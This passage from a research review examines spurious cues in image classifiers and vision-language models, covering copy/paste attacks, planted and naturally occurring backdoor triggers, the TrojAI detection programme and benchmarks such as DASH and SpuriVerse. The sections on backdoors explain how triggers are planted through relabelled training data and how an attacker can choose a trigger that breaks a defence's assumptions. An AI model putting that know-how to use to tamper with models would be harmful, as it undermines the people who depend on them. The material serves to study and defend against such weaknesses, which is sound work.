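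The same applies to spurious features. If a classifier has learned to associate red with hummingbirds, painting a red feeder blue would remove that cue. Painting it with zebra stripes would also add a competing cue. The classifier's weights don't change in either case, so it still associates red with hummingbirds. The new style changes which of its learned associations apply to the picture.

How often a cue matches the class in training can change its effect, even when the cue itself looks the same. In *Early Cue Precision Shapes Visual Shortcut Learning in Controlled Cue-Manipulation Benchmarks*, Park, Lee and colleagues (2026) assigned a texture to each of the ten classes in CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs, and laid these textures faintly over the pictures. They kept the textures the same in every condition but varied how often a training picture had the texture of its own class.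 They trained new final layers on top of fixed networks, then tested them on pictures in which object and texture disagreed. The classifiers chose the texture's class 4.9% of the time when the textures had matched the class in 10% of training pictures (the chance rate), 29.3% when 75% had matched, and 85.5% when all had.

The link can also change quickly. In networks that Park and colleagues trained from start to finish on pictures whose textures matched the class only at chance, texture determined 6.8% of the answers. After one more pass through training pictures in which texture strongly predicted the class, it determined 82.7%. A cue that tested as harmless in one style may therefore stop being harmless once someone fine-tunes the model on new pictures.

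## Cues that work in many images: pasted natural objects and backdoor triggers

MaungMaung and colleagues found that their generated red flower fooled classifiers in some scenes but not in others. They then asked whether a robust spurious feature could work as a backdoor, which they call a "context-independent spurious feature". A backdoor trigger is a pattern that makes a model give a chosen answer in almost any image that contains it. Attackers usually create one by tampering with the training data, for instance so that a small sticker makes a driving system classify a stop sign as a speed limit sign. Models learned cues such as feeders and flowers from ordinary photographs, and it is unclear whether any cue of this kind works as widely as a planted trigger.

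### Pasted photographs that change the label

Casper, Nadeau and colleagues (2021), in *Robust Feature-Level Adversaries are Interpretability Tools*, pasted a picture of a traffic light into a photograph of a bee. A ResNet-50 gave "bee" a probability of 55% for the original photograph and "fly" a probability of 97% for the edited one. The researchers call this a copy/paste attack because it combines two natural pictures to cause a particular error. For each attack, they show the six photographs, out of 50, in which the pasted object most increased the probability of the wrong class, so we can't tell from these examples how often the attack works.

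A follow-up, *Diagnostics for Deep Neural Networks with Automated Copy/Paste Attacks* (Casper, Hariharan and Hadfield-Menell, 2022), automated the search with a method called SNAFUE and counted the successes. The researchers paired each of ImageNet's 1,000 classes (the source) with the five other classes (the targets) that a ResNet-18 most often confused with it. For each of these 5,000 pairs, SNAFUE selected ten natural pictures from a pool of about 265,000. The researchers pasted each picture at random positions into 50 photographs of the source class, covering about 15% of each photograph. A patch's success rate is the share of photographs that the network assigned to the target class with the patch, minus the share it assigned to that class without it.

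Of the 50,000 patches, 3,451 (6.9%) had a success rate of at least 50%. The best patch reached that rate in 963 of the 5,000 pairs. In all but one pair, at least one patch fooled the network in at least one photograph.

Some of the errors have an obvious source in the training data. Adding a cat to an envelope changed the network's prediction to "carton", presumably because people photograph cats in boxes, and adding a young child to a tandem bicycle changed it to "tricycle". Other errors are harder to explain, such as red and orange cars supporting a prediction of "fiddler crab".

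Patches rarely worked between unrelated classes. Casper and colleagues tried to make a classifier mistake ten kinds of clothing, such as jerseys and trench coats, for ten kinds of traffic object, such as traffic lights. Only one of 1,000 patches succeeded in at least half of the photographs, though 54% succeeded in at least one. They know of no earlier copy/paste attack that was class-universal, meaning that it works across a whole source class, such as envelopes, but not necessarily on other classes. Their statement can only apply to unrelated classes, because they also reproduced six earlier attacks between mostly related classes in class-universal form.

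### How to read the 6.9%

The figure is too high as an estimate for natural pictures in general, because the ten patches for each pair were the best of 300 candidates, and the researchers seem to have screened them on the same 50 photographs they used to measure success. A patch can also cause an error by hiding part of the object. Because the network already confuses the target class with the source class, covering the flap of an envelope might be enough to produce "carton". A grey square in the same place would show how much of the effect comes from hiding, but hiding would hardly explain why the successful patches for envelopes had cats in common.

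However, this test is hard, because most of the source object stays in view. As a control, Casper and colleagues cut patches from photographs of the target class itself and screened them just as strictly. Only 10.4% of these patches reached a 50% success rate, so patches of the real objects did only slightly better than the misleading ones. In the 2021 study, pasting unscreened photographs of a random target class over a sixteenth of the image gave that class an average probability of 0.0024. Most real objects fail this test, so a natural cue that fails it isn't necessarily more dependent on context than the object it stands in for.

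A patch could change labels more often between related classes than between unrelated ones just because related classes have closer logits. As a made-up example, suppose a patch always adds 3 to the target class's logit. If "envelope" leads "carton" by 1 to 5, depending on the photograph, the patch changes about half of the labels. It changes none if "trench coat" leads "traffic light" by 8 to 12.

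Casper and colleagues (2021) also computed artificial patches that made the network classify images as "fly". The patches that worked on bees looked different from those that worked on traffic lights, so the best cue for "fly" depended on what else was in the picture. This might be an interaction, but a patch can also succeed by lowering the competing class's logit, and lowering "bee" may require a different pattern from lowering "traffic light".

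### Whether a trigger differs from a natural feature

Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues (2023) argue in *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks* that nobody can tell a backdoor trigger from a natural feature without making assumptions about the data. Many defences try to find tampered training pictures by looking for outliers, but this requires a description of normal data, which no one has for large photograph collections.

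In their first example, they added rendered hats to some of ImageNet's cat pictures without changing the labels, which were still correct. The trained classifier was then more likely to predict "cat" when a hat appeared on something else. Pictures taken by people who like to dress up their cats would contain the same correlation, and no one could tell from the pictures alone whether it came from an attack.

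In two further examples, nobody tampered with the training data. Adding a tennis ball to a photograph can make an ImageNet classifier label the whole image "tennis ball". In CIFAR-10's small pictures, antlers make a classifier more likely to label another animal as a deer.

Khaddaj and colleagues conclude that every defence relies on an assumption, stated or not. Some defences assume that tampered pictures form a separate group in the network's features, and others assume that the trigger is small. Still others assume that the tampered pictures don't help the model with clean ones. An attacker who knows the assumption can choose a trigger that breaks it. The hat, for example, is too large for some defences that look for small triggers.

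This is convincing as a claim about detection, but it doesn't show that natural spurious features work as widely as triggers. Two of the three examples are also not spurious features in the sense used here. "Tennis ball" is an ImageNet class, so that label is correct for an object in the picture, and antlers are part of a deer. By contrast, "hummingbird" is a wrong answer for the feeder photographs of Neuhaus and colleagues. Only the hat, which had to be planted, resembles the feeder, because it accompanies the class without being part of it.

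The tennis ball also seems to be an unusually strong object. It kept its label across rendered backgrounds better than an orange or a lemon did. SNAFUE's control suggests that most objects can't change a picture's label when pasted in as a small patch. SNAFUE would have excluded the ball as a candidate, because it discards any picture for which the target class is among the network's top ten answers.

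### What feature strength measures

Khaddaj and colleagues propose their own assumption, which is that the trigger is the strongest feature in the training set. They define a feature as any yes-or-no property of a picture, such as "contains a red square". To measure its strength, they train many models on random subsets of the data and look at pictures with the feature that the model has not seen. Let g(k) be the average margin on those pictures (how far the label given in the dataset leads the alternatives) when exactly k training pictures have the feature. Then

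strength at k = g(k + 1) − g(k)

A rare dog breed is a strong feature, because one more training picture of it helps a lot. Grass is a weak one.

In one experiment, researchers put a red square on 1% of CIFAR-10's training pictures, gave all of these the same label, and trained 100,000 models, each on a random half of the data. The more of these pictures a model had seen, the larger its margin in favour of the planted label on other pictures with the square. Seeing more of them did not affect the model's predictions on pictures without the square.

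Strength therefore measures how much another training picture changes the model, not how evenly a cue works across contexts, or even how well it works. In one experiment, 5% of the training pictures carried a trigger, and accuracy fell from 86.7% on clean pictures to 12.9% on pictures with the trigger. With ten classes, accuracy would be about 10% if every picture got the planted label, so the trigger worked nearly every time. Yet its measured strength was close to zero, because each model was trained on half of the data, which already contained so many examples of the trigger that one more made no difference. The trigger showed up as strong only when the models were trained on 30% of the data instead.

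We can also apply their definition to a single picture, which would let us compare a picture of a garden with one of a market. But we would still be comparing models with different training sets, and a test of context has to keep the model fixed.

### Natural objects as planted triggers

In one experiment, natural objects already in the photographs were much less reliable as backdoor triggers than patches or styles. Casper, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools*, planted 12 triggers in a ResNet-50 to see whether people could find them. The four patches, such as a smiley emoji, caused the planted answer in 92% to 98% of test pictures. The four styles, such as a jaguar pattern applied to the whole picture, did so in 82% to 100%. The rates for the four natural objects were 31% for a fork, 37% for a sandwich, 39% for an apple and 43% for a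 donut.

The objects had about twice as many relabelled training pictures as the patches, so a lack of examples doesn't explain the gap. Forks differ in size, angle and visibility, while a patch looks nearly the same every time. The software that detected forks presumably also made mistakes. And forks tend to appear with food, which has its own ImageNet classes that can compete with the planted answer. The rates don't show how much each of these factors contributed, but they show that a natural object can be an unreliable trigger even in a model trained to respond to it.

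Training can also restrict a trigger to one context. Researchers trained the same network on pictures of wallets with a green star, relabelled as orangutans, and it then called a wallet with the star an orangutan in 98% of cases. For each relabelled wallet, they had included a picture of something else with a star and its correct label, to teach the network to ignore the star elsewhere. This suggests that ordinary triggers work so widely because they appear on all kinds of training pictures, always with the same label, so ignoring the surroundings gives the model the best results in training. Hummingbird feeders mostly appear in gardens, so training does little to determine how a feeder affects the model's output in a market.

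### Backdoors that nobody planted

Some patterns have the same effect on a normally trained model in almost every image. Tao, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models*, found a patch covering 0.9% of the image that made an ordinary VGG16 give one chosen answer for 93.8% of ImageNet's 50,000 validation photographs. In 20 models trained on CIFAR-10, the best patch for each model worked on 76% to 96% of test images.

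Tao and colleagues call these natural backdoors. Their definition requires a model that is accurate on normal pictures and one fixed transformation that makes it assign most pictures to the target class, though people would still classify the altered pictures as before. They counted 315 in 56 models for images, text and program code. The count is generous because it includes triggers that replace half of a picture with material from another class, which worked 99.95% of the time on CIFAR-10. Patterns computed from three CIFAR-10 models usually also worked on more than 70% of pictures in models with other architectures. Tao and colleagues take this as evidence that the shared training data is the main cause.

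But only the training is natural here. The patches are computed and need not look like anything in a photograph. *Securing Code Understanding* (2026), which studies models that read program code, uses a stricter definition, in which a natural backdoor's trigger must come from features that occur in the training data, whereas a universal adversarial perturbation can be meaningless. Wenger, Bhattacharjee and colleagues (2022), in *Natural Backdoor Datasets*, use the term differently, for everyday objects such as jeans that already appear beside many other things in public photograph collections. Those objects become triggers only when someone relabels the pictures.

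Computed patterns and natural objects may lie on a continuum. *What Do Deep Nets Learn?* (2021) reports that patterns networks learn for a class from clean data can act like backdoors. *Isolate Trigger* (2025) describes triggers recovered from clean models for handwritten digits, traffic signs and faces. These triggers caused the models to assign 81%, 74% and 90% of pictures, respectively, to a single class. After a repair, the rates were below 0.3%, so the weakness can be removed once someone has found the pattern.

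Natural backdoors also make planted ones harder to detect. TrojAI, a programme run by the US intelligence research agency IARPA, had several teams build detectors for tampered models. According to Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues (2026), in *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report*, at least half of the teams wrongly flagged 4% to 14% of the clean models in nine of the first 12 rounds, and 1% to 3% in the other three. The evaluators suspected that the wrongly flagged models had learned shortcuts that resemble triggers, but they did not confirm this, and some detectors may simply have performed poorly with unfamiliar training data. They prefer the term "natural vulnerabilities" because "trojan" implies intent. This fits Khaddaj and colleagues' argument that an attack differs from an accident in how the data came about.

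### From a few contexts to nearly all

Context dependence is better treated as a scale than as a yes-or-no property. A simple measure is how often a cue triggers its effect in a stated collection of images. The choice of collection matters because the green star would score 98% on wallets and, if its training worked, very little on anything else.

| Cue | Pictures in the test | Result |
|---|---|---|
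| Natural patch, unrelated classes | Another object in view | 1 of 1,000 patches worked in at least half |
| Natural patch, related classes | Another object in view | 6.9% of patches worked in at least half |
| Fork, apple, sandwich or donut, planted | Photographs that contain the object | Worked in 31–43% |
| Feeder or red flower | Selected photographs without a hummingbird | Worked in 33–93%, depending on the classifier |
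| US flag, for "flagpole" | Selected photographs without a flagpole | Worked in 95–100%, depending on the classifier |
| Artificial patch, planted | Another object in view | Worked in 92–98% |
| Computed patch, clean VGG16 | All ImageNet validation photographs | Worked in 94% |

The rows are only roughly comparable because feeders and flags were often the only objects in the image, while the patches had to override another object. The tennis ball probably belongs near the top, but it is a real member of its class. Khaddaj and colleagues show that antlers and the planted hat shift predictions but don't give a rate, so these cues lie somewhere in the middle.

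A high position doesn't mean that the cue adds the same amount to the logit in every scene. If no rival class leads by more than 10, a trigger that adds 12 in one scene and 30 in another changes every label, despite the large interaction between trigger and scene. A cue that adds 4 in every scene may change only a few labels. The "context-independent spurious feature" that MaungMaung and colleagues ask about could therefore be one that always produces the same label or one that always adds the same amount to the logit. All the results in the table concern labels.

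The feeder illustrates how a network can learn a cue without always following it. *"World Knowledge" in the Weights* (2026) describes an automatic search of the connections between concepts inside a ViT-B/16, which again linked bird feeders to "hummingbird" and graffiti to "freight car". Neuhaus and colleagues had found the feeder association in a very different kind of network. But a ViT-B has the lowest of the feeder and flower rates in the table, 33%.

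The US flag is the best natural candidate for a cue that works in nearly all images. Its success rates match those of planted patches, but the way the photographs were selected probably inflates them. The flag was less effective in the small sample that Neuhaus and colleagues collected without a classifier.

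## Vision-language models that report objects a scene only suggests

When we ask a vision-language model "Can you see a fireboat in this image?", the answer depends mainly on the gap between the logits of "Yes" and "No". Objects no longer compete for a single label, so the model can report both a fireboat and a fountain if we ask about each. In the worked example at the start, the top label for a feeder in a market was "grocery store". That label would not compete with the answer to a yes-or-no question about hummingbirds, though the market might still make "No" more likely.

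A vision-language model processes the question together with the image, and rewording the question can change the answer, as it did in the tests of shape bias. For these models, context therefore has to include the prompt, the text that comes with the image.

Augustin, Neuhaus and Hein (2025), in *DASH*, measured how much the wording of a question affects these errors. For each of three models, they had collected photographs in which the model reported an object that was not there. They then worded the question about these photographs in 11 different ways. The table gives the percentage of wrong "yes" answers for five of the wordings.

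| Question | PaliGemma | LLaVA-NeXT (Vicuna) | LLaVA-NeXT (Mistral) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does this image have a …? | 89 | 89 | 81 |
| Does the image show a …? | 86 | 74 | 73 |
| Is there a … in this image? | 72 | 82 | 83 |
| Is … visible in the image? | 47 | 83 | 66 |
| Is … in the image? | 35 | 91 | 70 |

PaliGemma's training included questions worded much like the last one. The model seems to have learned to answer carefully when it gets that wording, but not when the same question is phrased differently. A trigger rate for a vision-language model therefore means little unless we know how the question was worded.

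### How DASH finds misleading photographs

DASH searches ReLAION-5B, a web-scale image collection, for real photographs that make a model report an object that isn't there. Augustin and colleagues ran it for 380 objects.

For each object, a language model writes 50 descriptions of scenes that might suggest the object without showing it. One version of the search, DASH-LLM, uses these descriptions directly. The other, DASH-OPT, turns each description into a picture with an image generator and adjusts the generator's inputs over 25 steps to minimise

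loss = −log P(the model answers "Yes") − log(1 − P(a detector finds the object))

The first term is small when the vision-language model reports the object. The second is small when a separate object detector doesn't find it, which stops the generator from simply drawing a fireboat.

For each description or generated picture, DASH then retrieves the 20 most similar images in the collection, for a total of 1,000 per object. It keeps an image if the model reports the object and the detector's confidence is below 0.1. For each image it keeps, it retrieves 50 more that look similar and applies the same two conditions. It then groups the images that meet both conditions into clusters.

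The searches found more than 19,000 clusters containing about 950,000 images. These totals roughly equal the sum of six searches, two for each model, so a photograph that misled several models probably counts more than once. Augustin and colleagues checked ten random images per object from one of the searches. They found the object in 5.2% of these images and could not tell whether it was present in another 7.8%.

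Many of the errors are easy to understand. PaliGemma reported a fireboat in pictures of water cannons and a cello in pictures of sheet music. It also reported a ptarmigan, a mountain bird, in pictures of bare mountainsides, perhaps partly because several mountains are called Ptarmigan Peak.

Other false reports are very odd. PaliGemma reported a leopard in pictures of beads, an apple in pictures of colourful Wellington boots and a sausage in pictures of baobab trees. "Leopard beads" exist, but the beads in these pictures did not have the leopard pattern. The Vicuna version of LLaVA-NeXT reported a beehive in portraits of women, perhaps because a beehive is also a hairstyle.

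Some of these cues may not be spurious features in the sense used so far, which requires the cue to appear with the class. Water cannons do appear with fireboats, but the beehive hairstyle shares only a name with actual beehives, and nobody has shown that beads appear with leopards.

### Similar pictures, new contexts and other models

The search for similar images shows that these errors are not limited to single photographs, since the clusters contain about 40 to 57 images on average. But DASH measures similarity between whole pictures, so the images in a cluster tend to share a scene as well as a cue. It also discards similar images that the model gets right, which could show where a cue stops causing errors. From the bead cluster, we can't tell whether the model would report a leopard if the same beads were on a kitchen table or a forest floor.

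Some of the cues seem quite narrow. For several of the images that misled PaliGemma, Augustin and colleagues show the most similar pictures in COCO and in Objects365, a collection of 1.7 million photographs. None of these pictures misled the model, even though some had similar objects, colours and composition. Objects365 has many trees, for example, but only baobabs produced the sausage error. Since these pictures differ from the misleading images in both cue and scene, the difference could be due to style, context or both.

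Other models made the same error at widely varying rates. Two versions of a model called Prismatic use the same language model but different vision encoders, the part that turns the image into numbers. One version made the error on 60% of the photographs on average, and the other on 43%. The language model's size mattered much less, with rates of 19% for Qwen2-VL 7B and 18% for the 72B version. Llama 3.2 had the lowest rate, 11%. Part of the variation comes from how readily a model answers "yes" to anything. The Prismatic version with more false reports also recognised 83% of the objects that were present, compared with 77% for the other version.

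For this reason, DASH-B, the benchmark that Augustin and colleagues built from their results, has both 1,341 photographs without the object and about as many with it. GPT-4o-mini correctly answered "no" for 77% of the photographs without the object, LLaVA-OneVision for 60% and PaliGemma for 26%. On POPE, an older test that covers only 80 kinds of object, models typically get about 96% of such questions right. The DASH-B scores do not estimate everyday error rates, because every photograph without the object had already misled two good models, Qwen2-VL 72B and Llama 3.2.

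### Training on some cues and testing on others

Yang and colleagues built SpuriVerse, a collection of 124 confirmed cues, from GPT-4o's mistakes. It covers many kinds of question besides whether an object is present. In 37% of the cases, the most eye-catching object draws the model away from the one the question is about. In another 33%, the cue is an object that often appears with the wrong answer, such as ski poles carried by someone who is walking. Yang and colleagues tested 15 models, and the table gives the percentage accuracy of six. Random guessing would score 40.7%.

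| Model | Original photographs | Redrawn images with the cue | Ordinary questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 29.0 | 50.0 | 85.5 |
| o4-mini | 33.1 | 51.5 | 82.0 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 27.4 | 37.4 | 78.8 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 20.2 | 34.6 | 80.6 |
| Qwen2.5-VL 32B | 37.9 | 42.4 | 77.6 |
| LLaVA-1.5 | 21.0 | 24.6 | 64.0 |

On the original photographs, all 15 models did worse than guessing. A picture that was merely confusing would bring accuracy down to the level of guessing, so the cues must be drawing models towards particular wrong answers. (The way the photographs were selected also lowers the scores somewhat.)

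Yang and colleagues then trained two models on the redrawn images for about 70% of the cues and tested them on unseen cues. On the original photographs for the unseen cues, accuracy rose from 35.2% to 78.4% for Qwen2.5-VL 7B and from 41.6% to 80.0% for Llama 3.2 11B. On ordinary questions, accuracy fell from 81.2% to 67.2% for Qwen and from 73.4% to 56.8% for Llama.

They suggest that the models learned to attend more to the whole scene, and that accuracy on ordinary questions fell because it had partly depended on shortcuts. But the models may instead have learned to avoid whichever answer seems most obvious, since the cue suggests a wrong answer in all of these training images. That would lower accuracy on ordinary questions, where the obvious answer is usually right. Adding ordinary questions to the training set reduced the trade-off, and Qwen then scored 64.8% on the unseen cues and 74.5%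 on ordinary questions.

Augustin and colleagues ran a related experiment with PaliGemma. They held back one cluster per object and trained the model on pictures from the other clusters, along with pictures that did contain the object. Before training, the model got every picture in the held-back clusters wrong, because DASH had selected pictures it got wrong. After training, it got 77.7% right, but the share of real objects it recognised fell from 81.1% to 76.0%. With better-matched pictures of some of the objects, that share rose to 85.1%, and accuracy on the held-back clusters was 57.6%. So training on some cues for an object helps with other cues for the same object, and it doesn't have to make the model worse at recognising the object itself.

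### The prompt as context

A prompt can weaken a cue's effect without any training. When Yang and colleagues warned GPT-4o that the image might contain spurious features and told it to describe them before answering, its accuracy on the original photographs rose from 16% to 42%, while its accuracy on ordinary questions fell by only 2 points. Asking for step-by-step reasoning without the warning raised accuracy on the original photographs to only 25%.

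Worked examples in the prompt can have a similar effect. In *In-Context Learning Can Help Vision-Language Models Overcome Training Priors*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026) used pictures that contradict what a model has learned to expect, such as a peacock with three legs. Models often answer "2" when asked how many legs the peacock has. Adding 16 examples of similar questions with correct answers to the prompt raised the accuracy of Qwen3-VL 235B by 27.2 percentage points on such pictures and by 2.9 points on ordinary ones. Accuracy on the ordinary pictures was already close to its ceiling, so the same shift in logits could have produced both gains. The difference therefore does not establish an interaction between prompt and picture.

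A prompt can also push a model towards an error. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) built *DO-Bench* from 124 generated scenes. Each contains an out-of-place object, and they edited out another object that would normally be there. They asked models whether each object was present, posing the question either on its own or after a false statement that began "I suspect", "I believe" or "I am certain". Many open models made more errors about the same pictures as the statements became more confident.

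In a smaller test with one family of models, they also cropped the picture to make the unexpected object easier to see. Cropping reduced the share of missed objects by a roughly similar amount at every level of confidence, so they conclude that the two influences are approximately separable. As in the feeder example, though, comparing percentages can give a different result from comparing logits.

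Barua, Mahowald and Rudman (2026), in *Vision-Language Models Integrate Conflicting Evidence Like Biased Bayesian Observers*, ran a test in log-odds, the logarithm of the odds of one answer over another. They paired 2,765 questions with an image and a text passage that supported different answers. For example, the passage might describe a grey sky while the photograph showed a blue one. They asked each question with both sources, with only one and with neither, then fitted

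log-odds with both = βₜ × text evidence + βᵥ × image evidence + log-odds with neither

Here the evidence from a source is the change in log-odds when the model gets that source alone. The weights βₜ and βᵥ allow for a model that relies more on one source than the other. Barua and colleagues fitted the weights on cases with at most one source degraded, either by blurring the image or by replacing words in the passage. They then used the fitted weights to predict new cases with both sources degraded.

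The formula accounted for 80% to 86% of the variation in log-odds in three of four small open models and 69% in the fourth. Adding an interaction term, the product of the text and image evidence, raised this by at most 0.1 percentage points. This is good evidence that the effects of text and image are mostly additive in these models. But the formula treats the image as a single source, so the result doesn't show whether the effects of a cue and a scene within the image are also additive.

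### Image clarity and prior strength

Vankadaru and DuTell (2026), in *Believing Is Seeing*, extended this approach to expectations a model already has, which they call its prior. In one picture, a pirate has an eagle on his shoulder. A model that expects a parrot may say "parrot" anyway. The scene only suggests a parrot, but unlike a photograph of a lone bird feeder, it also contains an object that contradicts the suggestion, the eagle.

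The researchers tested 11 open models with eight architectures, mainly on 500 images from WHOOPS, a collection of deliberately strange pictures. Each image came with a statement to complete. They used an image for a given model only if the model gave the expected answer without seeing it, which left roughly 400 images per model. When shown the clear image, the models gave the answer it supported in 64% to 82% of cases.

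Vankadaru and DuTell then blurred the images or added noise, and fitted

log-odds of the image's answer = a × log(clarity) − b × prior + c

The prior is the expected answer's lead in logits over the image's answer when the model sees no image, relative to the average. For a blur of radius σ, clarity is 1 / (1 + σ²), so it is 1 for an unblurred picture. A positive a means that clearer images have more influence, and a positive b means that stronger expectations do. Both weights were positive in all 11 models, and all were clearly different from zero except the prior's weight in Gemma-3 12B.

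For LLaVA-1.5, a was 0.31. A blur of radius 8 gives a clarity of 1/65, whose logarithm is −4.17, so the formula lowers the log-odds by about 1.3. If the model gives the image's answer 73% of the time without the blur, the blur reduces this to 43%. If a stronger prior has already reduced it to 50%, the same blur reduces it to 22%. The loss in log-odds is the same in both cases because the effects of the blur and the prior add.

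To check this, they let the weight of clarity vary with the strength of the prior, which did not improve predictions for images left out of the fitting. In 11 of 13 fits on WHOOPS, the 95% interval for the change in the clarity weight stayed within a fairly loose limit they had set in advance, half of that weight per standard deviation of the prior. In the seven fits where they blurred the image at the size the model receives, the intervals were tighter and ruled out changes larger than about a third of the weight per standard deviation.

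Gemma-3 12B showed an interaction of about that size on another collection, ViLP. Two of the 28 fits showed an interaction, and we would expect one or two by chance. "No detectable interaction" is a fair summary, but moderate interactions in individual models remain possible.

The effect of the prior also seems to be causal. When the researchers added words to the statement to strengthen or weaken the expectation, the answers of three LLaVA models moved in the predicted direction. So the prior in this formula depends partly on the prompt.

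Several of the models shrink every picture to a few hundred pixels across. When the researchers blurred the full-size picture, shrinking it removed most of the blur, so clarity seemed to have almost no effect on three models. When they blurred the image after shrinking it, the clarity weights for those models rose from about zero to between 0.31 and 0.33. Shrinking could also remove a subtle edit to a cue and make the cue look harmless.

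### The object and the rest of the picture

Vankadaru and DuTell next edited parts of the images. They blurred the contradicting object, added noise to it or turned it grey, and then did the same to everything else. They measured the margin, which is the logit of the answer the image supports minus that of the expected answer. In ten of the 11 models, all three edits lowered the margin more when applied to the object than to everything else. In Gemma-3 12B, this held for blur and noise but not for grey. Blurring the object alone lowered the margin by between 0.59 and 1.91 logits. Greying an area of the same size elsewhere in the image changed the margin by at most 0.13.

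Turning part of the image grey changed few answers. When a model had originally given the answer supported by the image, turning the object grey reversed 6% to 11% of answers, and turning the surroundings grey reversed 3% to 6%. The surroundings cover about nine tenths of the picture, so the object has far more influence for its size. When the whole image was heavily blurred, restoring only the object raised the share of image-supported answers by 10 to 35 percentage points.

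Editing the object may have a larger effect than editing everything else only in strange pictures. On NaturalBench, which pairs ordinary photographs with yes-or-no questions, the two edits moved the margin of three LLaVA models by about the same amount. The models' prior on this benchmark was mostly a general bias toward answering "yes" or "no", not an expectation about a particular object.

### Why this does not show that scene and cue add

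The two factors whose effects add up are the clarity of the whole image and the strength of a prior expectation. Neither separates the eagle from the pirate, because blurring affects both and the expectation is measured without any image. Testing whether the effects of a scene and a cue add up would again require four pictures, such as a pirate's shoulder and a falconer's glove, each with and without the eagle.

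The edits to parts of the picture come closer, because they measure the object's effect in both clear and blurred surroundings. But we can't subtract one result from the other, because the first is in logits and the second is a share of answers. Even if we could, we would be comparing clear and blurred versions of the same scene, not two different scenes.

The formula also describes an average over hundreds of images. If a cue is stronger in one scene and weaker in another, the average can still look additive. Clarity and the prior together explained only 3% to 10% of the variation in which answer a model gave (measured as deviance, the usual measure of misfit for this kind of formula), which leaves plenty of room for such differences. When a case where the model gave the image-supported answer was paired with one where it didn't, the formula gave the first a higher score only 60% to 71%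 of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

Barua and colleagues' formula explained far more, probably because they measured how strongly each image supported its answer. The blur radius is the same whether an eagle is obvious or hard to make out. The outcome in each case therefore seems to depend mostly on the particular image, possibly including how its scene changes the effect of a cue.

### Current frontier models

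In November 2026, Vankadaru and DuTell repeated the WHOOPS test on three commercial models. The table gives the percentage of answers that the image supported.

| Model | Clear image | Strongest blur | Strongest noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 90.1 | 76.1 | 79.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 92.0 | 84.2 | 87.9 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 95.1 | 90.8 | 92.4 |

These models go with the image more often than the open ones do, but even when the picture is clear, they give the expected answer in 5% to 10% of cases. These figures exclude the roughly one-tenth of replies that matched neither answer. Image clarity had a clear effect on all three models, while the prior had a clear effect only on GPT-6.1 Sol. However, the researchers had to use a measure of the prior taken from the open models, which makes a real effect harder to detect.

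WHOOPS tests whether a model overlooks something unexpected. Wang and colleagues' DO-Bench, which has results for slightly older models, tests whether a model reports expected objects that are missing. When GPT-5.2 reported an object, it was right 97.6% of the time, compared with 95.2% for Claude Opus 4.6 and 90.5% for Gemini 3 Flash. Gemini found 92.5% of the objects that were present, while GPT-5.2 found 80.5% and Claude 82.0%. GPT-5.2 and Claude therefore rarely reported an object just because the scene or the prompt suggested it, but they missed almost a fifth of the objects that did not seem to belong.

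## When a spurious feature stops being spurious

When MaungMaung and colleagues transferred the red flower's style to a backpack, the classifier stopped predicting "hummingbird", and they concluded that the feature "is not spurious anymore". That phrase can mean at least four things, and a cue can be "not spurious" in one sense but still spurious in the others.

### Four senses of "not spurious"

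The cue no longer triggers the class in this picture. This happened with the backpack and some of the flowers in the market.

If a hummingbird is sitting at a feeder, the label "hummingbird" is correct, but the feeder may still supply most of the evidence, and the classifier might have given the same answer without the bird. A label can even count as correct when the object is out of view. The robust network of Neuhaus and colleagues, for example, used the spurious cue to correctly classify some cropped test pictures of this kind, in classes such as "balance beam" and "puck".

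A feature can stop being spurious when it becomes a class of its own. Once "bird feeder" is one of the labels, it is the correct answer for a photograph of a feeder.

**A cue can stop being spurious when it reliably accompanies the class wherever people use the model.** *The pragmatic frames of spurious correlations in machine learning* (Bell and Wang, 2026) gives the example of tides and moonlight. The phase of the moon affects both, and neither causes the other, but a model could still predict changes in the tide fairly well from how bright the nights are.

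### A class for the feeder

Neuhaus and colleagues tested whether a cue stays spurious when it has its own label. ImageNet-21k, which has about 21,000 classes, includes classes for bird feeders, flags and eucalyptus, so they reasoned that these cues should no longer be spurious for "hummingbird", "flagpole" and "koala". The table gives the mean AUC over the 100 classes of Spurious ImageNet, where 1 would mean that the cue never misleads the ranking.

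| Network | Trained on the 1,000 classes only | Trained on ImageNet-21k | Then fine-tuned on the 1,000 classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B | 0.850 | 0.931 | 0.917 |
| ConvNeXt-L | 0.803 | 0.943 | 0.910 |

Dependence on the cues was lower with the larger label set, but it did not disappear. "Flagpole" remained strongly affected even though flags have their own class.

That is less surprising because the new label weakens the link between feeders and hummingbirds without removing it. The larger collection adds pictures of feeders without birds, but a photograph of a hummingbird at a feeder can still be labelled "hummingbird", so feeders still appear in pictures of that class.

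A new label could also improve the score without weakening the link. "Bird feeder" would take probability away from "hummingbird" even if the feeder added as much to the hummingbird logit as before. Fine-tuning provides a rough check because it removes the extra labels. ViT-B kept 0.067 of its 0.081 gain and ConvNeXt-L kept 0.107 of its 0.140, so competition from the new labels seems to explain only a small part of the improvement.

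It also isn't clear that the labels for the cues caused the improvement. EfficientNet-B5 improved from 0.829 to 0.924 when its training included 300 million extra photographs but no new classes, though the slightly larger EfficientNet-B6 reached only 0.875 with the same photographs. Training on more pictures may matter as much as having a label for the feeder. It would help to compare the classes whose cues gained a label with those whose cues didn't.

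Giving the cue its own class can also cause the opposite error. MaungMaung and colleagues suggest that a classifier might always predict the cue's class, even when the cue is a trivial part of the scene. It could then label a picture of a hummingbird "bird feeder" because of a small feeder in the corner.

### Rival definitions

Whether any of these changes stops a cue from being spurious depends on what was wrong with it originally. Bell and Wang reviewed 287 machine learning papers and recorded the reasons each paper gave for objecting to a correlation. A paper could give more than one.

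| Objection to the correlation | Papers | Share |
|---|---|---|
| It doesn't generalise to new data | 126 | 44% |
| It is irrelevant to the task | 104 | 36% |
| It is socially or ethically harmful | 80 | 28% |
| A human wouldn't use it | 53 | 18% |
| It is not causal | 12 | 4% |

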